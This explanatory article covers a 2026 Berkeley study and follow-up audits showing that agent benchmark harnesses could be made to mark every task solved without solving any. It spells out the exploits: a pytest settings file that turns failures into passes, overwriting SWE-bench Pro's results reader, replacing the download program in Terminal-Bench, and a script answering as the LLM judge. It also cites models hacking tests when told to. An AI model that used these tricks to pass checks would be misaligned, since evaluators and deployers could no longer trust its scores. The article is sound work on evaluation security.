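# How the Berkeley team's agents exploited benchmark harnesses to score without solving tasks (April 2026)

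## What the Berkeley team tested and how

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI agents, together with software that hands out the tasks and marks the results. Agents are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out tasks. They edit files, install programs and navigate web shops, so marking their work involves checking the state of those files and shops, not just reading an answer. Benchmark designers mostly leave this to software, since one run may include hundreds of tasks. Companies put the resulting percentage scores in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations and engineers use them to decide which model to deploy, as Buntz observed in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026).

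In April 2026 five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that an automated agent could get full or high marks on eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Hao Wang, a PhD student, led the work, and the others were Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song. Their report was public by 11 April, when hrbrmstr wrote about it in the blog post *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (2026). On 12 May the five and a sixth author, Hanchen Li, followed it with a paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It described BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for weaknesses of this kind, which they applied to ten benchmarks, five of them from the April set.

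### One task on its way through a harness

The software that sets up a benchmark's tasks, runs the agent and produces the score is the harness. (The word has a second use. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an "agent harness", or scaffold, is the software that turns a language model into an agent by passing it instructions and carrying out the actions it asks for. Here "harness" always means the benchmark's software, and "scaffold" the agent's.)

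SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 software repair tasks based on real fault reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each task, the harness starts a container, which is an isolated software environment, with a copy of the project from before the fault was fixed. The agent gets the fault report, reads the code, runs commands, edits files and submits a patch, which is a list of its changes. The harness then applies the patch to the project in a container and runs the project's tests there. The scorer, the part of the harness that decides whether a task was solved, reads the test output. It counts the task as solved if the tests that the fault broke now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The leaderboard score is the number of solved tasks divided by 500.

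Other benchmarks use different scorers. On WebArena, where agents work in a browser, the scorer checks page addresses and contents, and for tasks that change data it also checks the records behind the page. OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop computer, and its scoring scripts check files, application settings and databases afterwards. When a task ends in a written reply, the scorer may compare the reply with a reference answer, the correct answer stored by the benchmark's designers, or pass it to an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the reply.

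All of this presupposes isolation, meaning that the agent can neither read nor change anything the scorer relies on. There are openings at every stage of the run:

- **Set-up.** The reference answers may lie in a file, or on a public website, that the agent is able to open.
- **The agent's work.** Many harnesses give the agent full administrator rights inside its container. An agent with those rights can replace ordinary programs that the tests will need later.
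- **Scoring.** The tests may run in the container the agent has been working in, or on files that its patch brought along. The scorer may take its verdict from a log or results file that the agent's own code was able to write. Some scorers go further and execute the agent's text as code, and an LLM judge reads the agent's reply in the same prompt as its own instructions.
- **Reporting.** If the harness leaves crashed tasks out of the total, the percentage for the remaining tasks goes up.

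Some of these openings come from a sound design principle. There are usually many good ways to do a job, so it makes sense to check the result and ignore the route. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, follows this principle strictly. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for programming inside a game engine, describes Terminal-Bench's tests as checking only the final state of the container, not the agent's commands. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking the database protects the benchmark against agents that falsely claim success, but not against an agent that can add the reservation to the database without booking the flight.

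Harnesses also sometimes score agents too low. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, treats a score as the output of a pipeline that runs from building the tasks, through recording the agent's run, to scoring and reporting, with errors possible at each step. In an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the scorer had rejected valid work and otherwise because the task itself was broken. The Berkeley team looked only for errors that favoured the agent and that an agent could cause on purpose.

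### Reward hacking and contamination

Reward hacking means raising a score by means other than doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually shifts towards whatever increases that reward. If the reward has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it. NIST, the US standards institute, gave this history in a November 2025 background page. It said the problem has spread from training to testing because agents that can write and run code can act in extremely flexible ways, which gives them many more chances to find solutions the designers didn't foresee.

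Contamination differs from reward hacking in that the harness can work correctly and the score can still mislead. A model is contaminated when its training data included the test questions and their answers, so it may recall a solution instead of working it out. In February 2026, OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). A contaminated model can submit a working patch, and the scorer correctly reports that it passed the tests, but the pass is not good evidence of the model's skill. With reward hacking, the patch may fix nothing, so the score is wrong even about whether the patch works.

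The remedies differ too. New or secret tasks help against contamination, but they don't fix a harness that lets an agent write its own test results, because an exploit, a way to get marks from a harness without doing the task, works on new tasks as well as old ones. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the way out of the contamination problem. In April, the Berkeley team reported scoring 100% on it without making a single repair.

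Sometimes an agent finds the reference answer during the test, in a file or on the web, and copies it. People classify this as either contamination or reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call it "solution contamination" and use "grader gaming" for tricks that exploit the scorer. Their "solution contamination" belongs with reward hacking, as Wang and colleagues also treat it, because the agent looks up the answer while the test is running rather than learning it from training data.

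According to NIST, a measurement's validity depends on whether the result violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was cheating. This view is useful for the Berkeley experiments because they often involved no model that could have intended to cheat.

### The April scores

The April report covered benchmarks from several fields. Buntz described the pattern of the results but did not name the five benchmarks at the top. The newsletter *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked* lists the scores by benchmark name.

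| Benchmark | What the tasks ask for | Number of tasks | Score in April without solving any | Also in the May paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software projects | 500 | 100% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer and more realistic programming work | 731 | 100% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench | Install, configure and debug software from a command line | 89 | 100% | Yes |
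| FieldWorkArena | Carry out tasks drawn from real field work | 890 | 100% | No |
| CAR-bench | Assist a driver within set policies | – | 100% (hallucination tasks) | No |
| WebArena | Get things done on websites | 812 | about 100% | Yes |
| GAIA | Answer real-world questions using the web and other tools | – | about 98% | No |
| OSWorld | Operate desktop applications | 369 | 73% | Yes |

According to the newsletter, the CAR-bench figure covers only the benchmark's "hallucination" tasks, in which the agent lacks something it needs and should say so. Buntz's headline puts six benchmarks at 100%, but the article itself gives five at 100% and WebArena at roughly 100%. That rounding is less misleading than the claim, made by both the newsletter and hrbrmstr, that all eight benchmarks were exploited to near-perfect scores. On OSWorld, the agent could get less than three-quarters of the marks in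 April.

Real agents scored well on these benchmarks in 2026, but lower than the Berkeley exploits. OpenAI later reviewed SWE-bench Pro and found that the pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which compares several scaffolds, reports a best score of 75.3% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting.

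According to Buntz's summary, the team argued that the underlying problem is a general failure of isolation, not just bugs in the scoring code. The article does not explain how the team carried out its runs or under what rules, so the procedure and rules below come from the May paper and describe the work reported there. The April work probably followed much the same method, since Wang's GitHub profile already offered BenchJack that month.

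### Three stages of an audit

Most defences against reward hacking check an agent's actions afterwards, often by having another language model read the record of the run. Wang and colleagues objected that this can catch a hack only once an agent has tried it, and that the detectors are unreliable. They wanted to find the weak points in a benchmark before any agent was tested on it.

They began by hand. Starting from a reported incident on SWE-bench, they built an exploit themselves, then went through other published cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes of weakness, from poor isolation to careless string matching. BenchJack automates the search for those eight classes. It is a program that steers an existing coding agent through an audit, one stage at a time, and passes the findings of each stage on to the next. For all the results in the paper the coding agent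 was Claude Code, made by Anthropic. (The paper contradicts itself on a detail here: the main text puts the auditor inside a container for these runs, while the appendix has it on an isolated machine with the container switched off.)

In the first stage, reconnaissance, the auditing agent reads the benchmark's source code to map the harness: which program starts an evaluation, which functions compute the score, where the task definitions and reference answers are, what environment the evaluated agent runs in, and whether an LLM judge is involved. Most importantly, it looks for trust boundaries, the places where something the evaluated agent controls flows into the scorer. The auditing agent must also list every task in the benchmark, using a script instead of typing them out, so that later claims about how many tasks an exploit covers are based on a definite total.

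In the second stage, the flaw scan, the auditing agent must decide whether each of the eight classes of weakness is present, absent or uncertain, and cite the lines of code that support its verdict. Every finding goes into a ledger with the tasks it affects and a severity grade on a four-step scale. The team also used conventional code-scanning tools, which are good at tasks such as flagging every place where a harness runs text as code. These tools are poor at spotting logic errors, such as a scorer that awards the mark without checking the answer, so their output served as leads for the agent to follow up.

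The third stage tests the suspected faults, since some are harmless in practice and others are misreadings by the auditor. The auditing agent has to build an exploit, run it against the benchmark and get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. Wang and colleagues say they chose this target because scores are easy to verify, unlike findings. If the harness marks all 500 tasks as solved by an exploit, the weakness is clearly real. The agent revises the exploit to cover more tasks, and a separate step checks the scripts and records only the tasks on which the exploit succeeded. The hack rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that an exploit gets marked as solved.

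The May paper's two kinds of result therefore deserve different degrees of confidence. In the second stage, where a language model read the code, BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. The third stage produced ten working exploits, one for each benchmark. Nine of them reached what the team called near-perfect scores. The exploit for AgentBench, a mixed collection of task types, worked for only one type and got 300 of 903 tasks marked as solved.

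BenchJack can also run as a single set of instructions that a coding agent loads and follows from start to finish. This version is easier to use, but the team warned that it is more prone to false alarms because it lacks the retries and second checks. They did not use it for the published numbers.

### What counted as a valid exploit

Anyone who controls a computer can make it display a score of 100%, for example by editing the scorer. For the exploits to reveal anything about the benchmarks, the team had to rule out tricks available only to the person running the test. The instructions to the auditing agent repeatedly state this requirement.

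The exploit had to start the evaluation through the benchmark's official entry point, the same program an honest tester would use. Nobody was allowed to change the benchmark, including its scorer, before the run. The agent under test could interfere only during the run, through its ordinary actions. Wang and colleagues class earlier tampering as cheating rather than reward hacking, because it would show only that the tester was dishonest.

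The remaining rules limit what the agent could do. It could use only information a model can observe during an evaluation and take only actions a model can take. If the benchmark came with a working scaffold, the exploit had to use it. If there were only example agents, the exploit's agent could have no more tools than they had, and if there were none, it could have only the minimum tools the tasks require. The rules barred memorised answers, downloaded files and anything the agent might learn from its own configuration. The exploit could not assume an internet connection or a copy of the answers on the machine unless the benchmark's instructions described how to run an agent. It also could not depend on a user having set up the evaluation wrongly.

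These strict rules make the results more interesting than a demonstration that software can be altered, but the enforcement was less strict. To catch violations, the team prompted the auditing agent to read through its own scripts and correct any that it thought broke a rule. At least one exploit still seems to conflict with the rules. MLE-bench uses machine-learning problems from past competitions on the website Kaggle and keeps the correct labels for the test data hidden. The May exploit downloaded the original public data and reconstructed the hidden labels from it. An agent with internet access could do that, so the weakness in the benchmark is real, but the exploit is hard to reconcile with the ban on downloading files, which the paper does not address.

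### A script in place of the model

The rules required a normal agent, but it didn't have to contain a language model. For benchmarks with a working scaffold, the instructions called for a stand-in model, a script that returns fixed replies in place of a language model.

This is possible because of how agents are built. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the current situation, the model replies with the next action, and the scaffold carries it out and reports the result. The model usually runs on a remote server. If a small script receives the scaffold's messages instead and replies in the expected format, the scaffold still carries out the actions and the scorer still checks the results, and neither can detect that no model was involved.

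A script suits a study of harnesses better than a real model, which may refuse to cheat, cheat badly, or solve some of the tasks honestly. In each case, the result would reflect the model's behaviour as well as the quality of the harness. A script does the same thing every time, costs almost nothing to run, and removes any suspicion that ability affected the score. The May exploit for SWE-bench Verified submitted the same patch for all 500 tasks, which is strong evidence that its score had nothing to do with the individual bugs.

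On WebArena, an LLM judge grades some of the tasks, and the harness sent its requests to the judge and to the agent's model to the same address. The script standing in for the model answered both, so it gave the agent's answer and then, as the judge, declared that answer correct. A real agent can't write the judge's replies in a normal run, so for those tasks the May result goes beyond the team's own rule about actions open to a model. The 100% hack rate on WebArena's 812 tasks includes them. Wang and colleagues also described a different weakness in the same judge, which an agent could exploit through the wording of its answer, but the script didn't test that weakness because it supplied the judge's replies itself.

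The statement that "agents exploited" these benchmarks covers two different kinds of agent in the May experiments. The auditor, Claude Code, designed the exploits. It was a capable model with access to the harness's source code, clear orders to find a way to cheat, and repeated attempts to get it right. The agent under test, often a scaffold connected to a script, carried out the exploits. The team never gave an ordinary model an ordinary task to see whether it would cheat. They acknowledge that they do not show frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might find some of them hard to construct in practice. They rely on other people's work for evidence that real models hack rewards unprompted.

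A hack rate is the share of tasks on which a harness would give credit to an agent that behaved in a certain way, not a measure of how many agents have behaved that way. The conclusion hrbrmstr drew from the April report, that benchmark scores "measure, well, nothing", goes further than the experiments support, because a benchmark can have a hack rate of 100% while every score on its leaderboard is honest. But its designers would have to examine the runs to show that the scores are honest, since they couldn't rely on the harness to have prevented cheating. The April scores call for the same caution, as even less has been reported about who or what produced them. Buntz mentions an "exploit agent" but doesn't say whether its replies came from a language model or a script.

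## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: submitted code that could change its own test results

In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, an agent has to repair or extend a real software project, and its work is graded with the project's own tests. In May, Wang and colleagues submitted code that repaired nothing, yet all 500 Verified tasks and all 731 public Pro tasks were marked as solved. The April report also gave scores of 100% for both. Buntz doesn't explain how the team reached the April scores, so the account of the mechanisms is based on the May paper.

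### How a repair becomes a score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The researchers kept accepted requests that fixed a reported fault and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the fix and kept only the requests where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

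Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair because the bug report was vague or the tests required something the report didn't mention. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task. In August 2024, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced the result, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released with the SWE-bench team as a replacement for the original set.

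One of the 500 tasks concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. A user had complained that pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. The agent sees the complaint and the unrepaired code, but not the tests, and submits its change as a patch.

The harness applies the patch to pylint in a container. It then copies in the test files from the human programmer's pull request, overwriting any changes the agent made to them, and runs the tests with pytest, the test program that pylint and many other Python projects use. Pytest prints the name and outcome of each test, and the harness saves this output as a log.

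The scorer searches the log for tests marked as passed and compares their names with two lists. The first list contains the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second contains the tests that passed both before and after the fix, a median of 51 per task in the original SWE-bench. Every test on both lists has to pass.

The scorer works from text that a program printed in a container where the agent's code was also running. It never runs a test or examines the repaired code.

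### The settings file in SWE-bench Verified

Overwriting the test files is sensible, because an agent could otherwise delete difficult tests or rewrite them so that they always pass. But the harness restores only the files that the human pull request changed. It leaves any new files in the submission alone, since a real fix may well need them.

Pytest automatically loads a settings file if the project has one. Developers use this file to set up things that many tests share, such as a temporary database, and to add extensions to pytest. An extension can edit each test's result before pytest prints it. This has legitimate uses, such as attaching extra information to a failure.

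Together, these two ordinary features let a submission change its own test results. A submission can include a new settings file, which the harness leaves in place and pytest loads. The team's nine-line file changed every result to a pass. The bug remains and the tests for it fail, but the log lists them as passed. The scorer reads only the log, so it counts the task as solved.

The file doesn't depend on the fault, the project or the names of the tests, so a single patch could serve for the whole benchmark. The agent doesn't need administrator rights, internet access or even the ability to run code. Jimenez and colleagues originally tested models that received some of the project's files and wrote a patch in reply, and a model of that kind could have submitted the same file.

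Wang and colleagues report that the exploit worked on all 500 tasks when they ran it through the official harness, but their description of it doesn't fully explain that result. A pytest settings file has no obvious effect on the tasks from Django, a web framework whose tests run under a different program with its own output format. The pylint task is also hard to explain, because its tests call a function that the human fix created. Without that function, pytest can't load the test file, and there would be no results for the settings file to change. The exploit may have contained more than the paper prints. Elsewhere in the paper, the team claims only that this method passes "almost all" of the tasks, which fits the published mechanism better. Either way, the design fault is real and affects a large part of the benchmark.

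The exploit would also be easy to spot in the patch, which would contain a test settings file where the repair should be. But someone would have to open the patch, because the exploit can't be detected from the score alone.

### The results reader in SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder than Verified and less likely to have appeared in models' training data. They pointed out that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. In Pro, every reference solution changes at least ten lines, and they average 107 lines across about four files. Many Pro tasks ask for a new feature rather than a repair.

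To limit contamination, the developers chose public projects whose licences make it legally awkward for companies to train commercial models on them, and they bought private code from start-ups. Pro has 1,865 tasks. Scale AI published 731 and is holding back 858 to check later whether models have become too closely fitted to the public ones. The other 276 use the start-ups' code and are private for legal reasons. The developers also added written requirements to each task, including function names wherever the tests depend on them, so an agent facing something like the pylint task would know what to call the new function.

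Pro's scoring follows the same principle as Verified's, with one list of tests that the change should fix and another of tests that it shouldn't break. But Verified is all Python, while Pro's public tasks also cover Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. Test programs for different languages print their results in different ways, so Pro adds a step between the tests and the scorer, in which a small program converts the printed output into a results file in a standard format.

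In SWE-bench Pro, the program that read the test output was in the same container as the submission, where the submission's code could overwrite it. The program ran after the tests, which run the submission's code, so the team's submission replaced it beforehand with a version that reported passes regardless of the actual results. The exploit for Verified had to change what pytest printed, but this one didn't, because the printed output no longer affected the reported results.

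This was easier because the scorer only checked that all the required tests appeared among the passes in the results file, and ignored anything else in the list. The replacement reader therefore didn't need to identify the required tests. It collected everything that looked like a test name from the project's test files and reported all of it as passed.

The scorer also seems to have ignored signs of failure. When the team repaired Pro, they added rules that reject a run if a required test also appears as failed or if the test run ends with an error. These rules, or requiring an exact match, would have made the exploit harder to write. They wouldn't have been enough alone, because a submission that controls the reader can put anything in the results file.

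The method for getting the submission's code to run early enough depended on the programming language, because each test program loads files differently. For one JavaScript project, the team didn't have to replace the reader, because it already accepted finished results from the printed output. The exploit worked on all 731 tasks through the official harness.

On Pro, the team tested only the public tasks. If Scale AI scores the private ones with the same software, keeping them secret would have given little protection, because the exploit takes the test names from the project it runs in. Pro was much easier to repair than Verified. After one round of fixes, a new exploit still succeeded on 80% of the tasks in Verified but only 23% of those in Pro.

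### Other faults in the reporting

BenchJack found several more weaknesses in how the Verified harness keeps and reads its records. The team didn't need them for the main exploit, and their severity varies considerably.

If a report for a task already exists, the harness treats the task as scored and skips it, which helps when someone has to restart a long run that crashed. The harness didn't check that the report belonged to the submission being scored, or that any tests had produced it. Wang and colleagues describe planting reports in advance as a lower-effort variant of their exploit. But the reports are on the computer that runs the harness, outside the container, where an agent in a normal run shouldn't be able to write. Under the team's own rules, planting them would be cheating by the tester.

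An agent can exploit other faults. The harness prints a marker before and after the test results so that the scorer can find them in the log, but the markers are plain text, and any code running in the container can print them too. If the scorer found no results between the markers, it searched the entire log, so a line printed at some other stage could count as a pass. The scorer also gave credit for tests labelled as expected failures, even though programmers use that label for known problems they haven't fixed yet.

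The scorer marked a task as solved if both of its lists of required tests were empty. This fault is probably harmless for now, because Jimenez and colleagues kept only tasks with at least one test that the fix turned from failing to passing, so no existing task should have two empty lists. It could matter if somebody reused the scorer for a new collection of tasks and made a mistake in preparing the data.

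The SWE-bench Pro harness built part of its test script from unchecked text in the task data. An agent can't normally edit that data, so the risk is that a third party could tamper with the dataset to run commands on the tester's system.

### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, before the Berkeley team published anything and for reasons unrelated to the harness. The best scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

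OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. OpenAI gives the pylint task as an example, where the tests require a function with a specific name that isn't in the bug report, so an agent can make the diagrams work and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that the agent had no reason to provide. For instance, one pull request to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had assorted other flaws.

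The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or roughly 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the real share is higher if any of the others are faulty too. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in Verified, with up to 15 exchanges to draw out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge.

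The two problems make each other worse. If a test demands a function name that the description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that works out the solution. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model referred to an option required by the tests but not by the description, and recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

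Wang and colleagues misreport this audit in the introduction to the May paper. They write that most of the problems OpenAI sampled had faulty tests that a wrong solution could pass, but OpenAI found that the tests reject correct solutions. Such tests make honest models look worse, so the finding doesn't support the paper's case about inflated scores. OpenAI's 59.4% is therefore not evidence of reward hacking or a second source for what the Berkeley team found. The mistake doesn't affect the exploits, which the team demonstrated separately.

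By the team's count, a nine-line file that fixes nothing gets credit for all 500 tasks on Verified, yet an agent that properly repairs the diagram tool in pylint may not get credit for its work.

### Where the two benchmarks stand

When OpenAI dropped Verified, it recommended Pro, where its tests had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The next day, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, made with the help of Claude. The most common fault was that many tests barely checked what the task required. In one task, an agent could pass only by getting the answer wrong, because the tests came from a version of the project that still contained the mistake.

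In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in Pro were broken and retracted the company's recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 to be broken. Some tasks had the same faults as those in Verified, such as tests that were too strict, but this time OpenAI also found tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. The May paper's description of the Verified audit is therefore wrong for that audit but partly true of the later audit of Pro.

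A lenient test is very different from the weakness the Berkeley team exploited. It affects one task, and an agent may benefit from it unintentionally by submitting a half-finished feature. Overwriting the reader affected every task and required a submission designed to do so. Replacing all the lenient tests would not have affected the Berkeley exploit.

The Center for AI Safety switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro because the best models were nearing the maximum score on Verified. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied fixes from the projects' history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Developers still use Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, includes Pro results, though the developers altered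 the official container so that agents couldn't look up the answers in the projects' history.

Verified also remains in use, with warnings. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still explains how the group runs it. The agent has no network access, later project history is removed, and the agent is told not to modify the tests. The first two measures keep the agent from looking up the human fix. The instruction is mainly meant to stop honest agents from failing by accident, and the page lists no safeguard against a submission that changes its own results.

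In November, Ganhotra (2026) argued in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Most of these items address bad tasks and contamination. The trail would do more against the Berkeley exploits if it also included the submitted patches and complete test logs, so that outsiders could see what produced each pass.

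It is unclear whether the official harnesses have changed since May. Wang and colleagues describe their repairs as "merged or proposed" without saying which ones the benchmarks' maintainers accepted. The maintainers of Verified and Pro do not appear to have replied publicly to the Berkeley findings. SWE-bench's page on Verified describes it as a subset "for reliable evaluation of coding agents and language models". A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited all of Pro and judged 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the project's repository and got no answer.

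## Terminal-Bench: tests run on a machine the agent had already altered

Terminal-Bench tasks often require an agent to change a computer by installing a program, starting a server or repairing a configuration, rather than submit a patch as on SWE-bench. The harness therefore ran its tests on the computer where the agent had just worked. In May, Wang and colleagues altered that computer before the tests began, and the harness marked every task as solved. The April report also gave a score of 100%.

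### What an agent has to do

A team led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a research funder, released the first version of Terminal-Bench in May 2025 with 80 tasks. The agent controls a Linux computer by typing text into a command line. According to Terminal-Bench's launch announcement, the tasks range from configuring networks to playing games. In one, the agent gets a spectrum from a laboratory instrument and has to fit curves to two known peaks. The file gives wavelengths, but scientists usually state the positions of these peaks in wavenumbers. An early agent missed this, searched for the peaks in the wrong places and reported some with negative heights.

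Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a container, a set of tests and a solution that a person has checked. The solution shows that the task is possible, and the agent isn't supposed to see it. A task counts as solved if all its tests pass. Epoch AI explains that each leaderboard score is for a particular model working with a particular scaffold.

Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced a harder set of 89 tasks in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, which people and language models had checked more thoroughly than the old ones. Some of the old tasks were unreliable. One involved downloading from YouTube, which changed its defences against automated downloads so often that a working solution could fail the next day. The new version came with a new harness, Harbor, which can run thousands of cloud containers at once.

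### Why the tests ran in the agent's container

Terminal-Bench's original instructions told task designers to leave the tests out of the container. The harness copied them in after the agent had finished, and a test script then installed the software the tests needed. Harbor kept this procedure, which stops the agent from reading the tests while it works and keeps its environment free of software unrelated to the task.

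There was also a good reason to run the tests in the same container. A test that received only copies of the agent's files couldn't check whether a program was still running. For example, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide by one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer and leave it running at the login screen. The tests searched the simulated disk for 12 Windows files and required a screenshot to be at least 85% similar to a reference image. The task took too long to run and never made it into the official set.

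In most tasks the agent had full administrator rights. Bercovich acknowledges that these rights make reward hacking easier, and Terminal-Bench also supports agents without them. But he prefers to give agents full rights because otherwise they waste time on permissions and the task becomes harder in an uninteresting way.

Each of these decisions makes sense, but together they left the programs that run the tests unprotected. Copying the tests in late protects only the test files. Running them requires a command-line program to start the test script, a download program to fetch the testing software, and a test runner to open the test files. The first two were already on the computer the agent controlled, and the third was downloaded using them. An agent with administrator rights could replace any of these programs without changing the tests.

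### A substitute for the download program

The May exploit replaced the standard program for downloading files. When the test script later used that program to fetch the testing software, it received a fake version that recorded a pass and printed what looked like successful test results without running any tests.

Fetching the testing software at the last minute kept the agent from tampering with it beforehand, but this didn't protect the tests because the agent had already replaced the program that did the fetching.

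The exploit, like the settings file on SWE-bench Verified, did not depend on the content of any task. Every agent on this benchmark can type commands, and replacing a program requires nothing more. One exploit worked on all the tasks, so their test scripts evidently fetched the testing software in much the same way.

The April score probably came from a similar method. hrbrmstr describes it in one line as a wrapper that replaced system programs with substitutes that pass the tests.

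Wang and colleagues give two different task counts for May and don't explain the difference. The benchmark table in their paper lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench, but the appendix reports success on 241 out of 241. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, but no official release has 241. Terminal-Bench's *Dataset Registry* once listed an unreleased working set of 117 tasks, which matches neither count.

It is also unclear which harness the Berkeley team tested. They describe a scorer that reads the printed test results, as the original harness did, but their exploit also wrote a passing result to the kind of file Harbor uses. Both harnesses had the main weakness, since they copied the tests into the agent's container and installed the testing software there.

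### No results counted as a pass

The audited scorer also had a logic fault. It collected the test results in a list and counted the task as solved if every result was a pass. An empty list met this condition because it contained no failures, so a run in which the scorer found no test results counted as a solved task.

The main exploit supplied fake results, so it didn't need this fault. But an agent could have used the fault by stopping the tests from producing any output, which is easier than imitating a successful run. An agent that wasn't trying to cheat might even have benefited if it accidentally damaged the testing software while working. SWE-bench Verified had a similar fault, but triggering it would have required a mistake in preparing the task data. On Terminal-Bench, the list came from the test run, which the agent could disrupt.

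The fix is to require at least one result. Harbor had already dropped this scoring method for a different reason. The program that interpreted the printed results was part of the harness, so each task depended on code stored outside it. In Harbor, the task's own test script decides the result and writes it to a file. This removed the faulty check, but as long as the tests ran in the agent's container, the harness still relied on a file that the agent's programs could write.

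BenchJack also found narrower faults. A few tasks could leave the reference solution in files available to the agent, and the tests for two others ran agent-supplied text as code.

### What models found when told to cheat

The auditor that designed the Berkeley exploit could read the harness's source code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October paper from another group, tested how far models get without seeing the code that checks their work. The researchers gave three leading models 1,860 command-line tasks from five sets, including two versions of Terminal-Bench, and told them to look for shortcuts that would pass the tests.

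In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), an LLM judge reviewed the 4,848 runs that passed and classified 75% as hacks rather than real solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no false alarms. In total, the models hacked 409 tasks (22%), including 171 from the Terminal-Bench family.

Bercovich gives a lower figure of just over 15%, based on a dataset of 331 hackable tasks. Both datasets contain exactly 3,632 hacking runs, so they probably come from the same experiment with the tasks counted differently. The two figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

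The gap between 22% and 100% exists partly because the Berkeley auditor could look for a fault shared by every task, while the models had to guess how each task's tests worked. Bercovich says some of the models' hacks replaced system programs, as the Berkeley exploit did. Wang and colleagues had questioned whether models could construct exploits like theirs in practice. At least some can when told to cheat, though the experiment doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted.

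### Later versions

The maintainers have released three new versions since the April report. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* gives the dates and the number of tasks.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Where the tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | The agent's container |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | The agent's container |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | The agent's container |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | A separate container |
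| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | A separate container |

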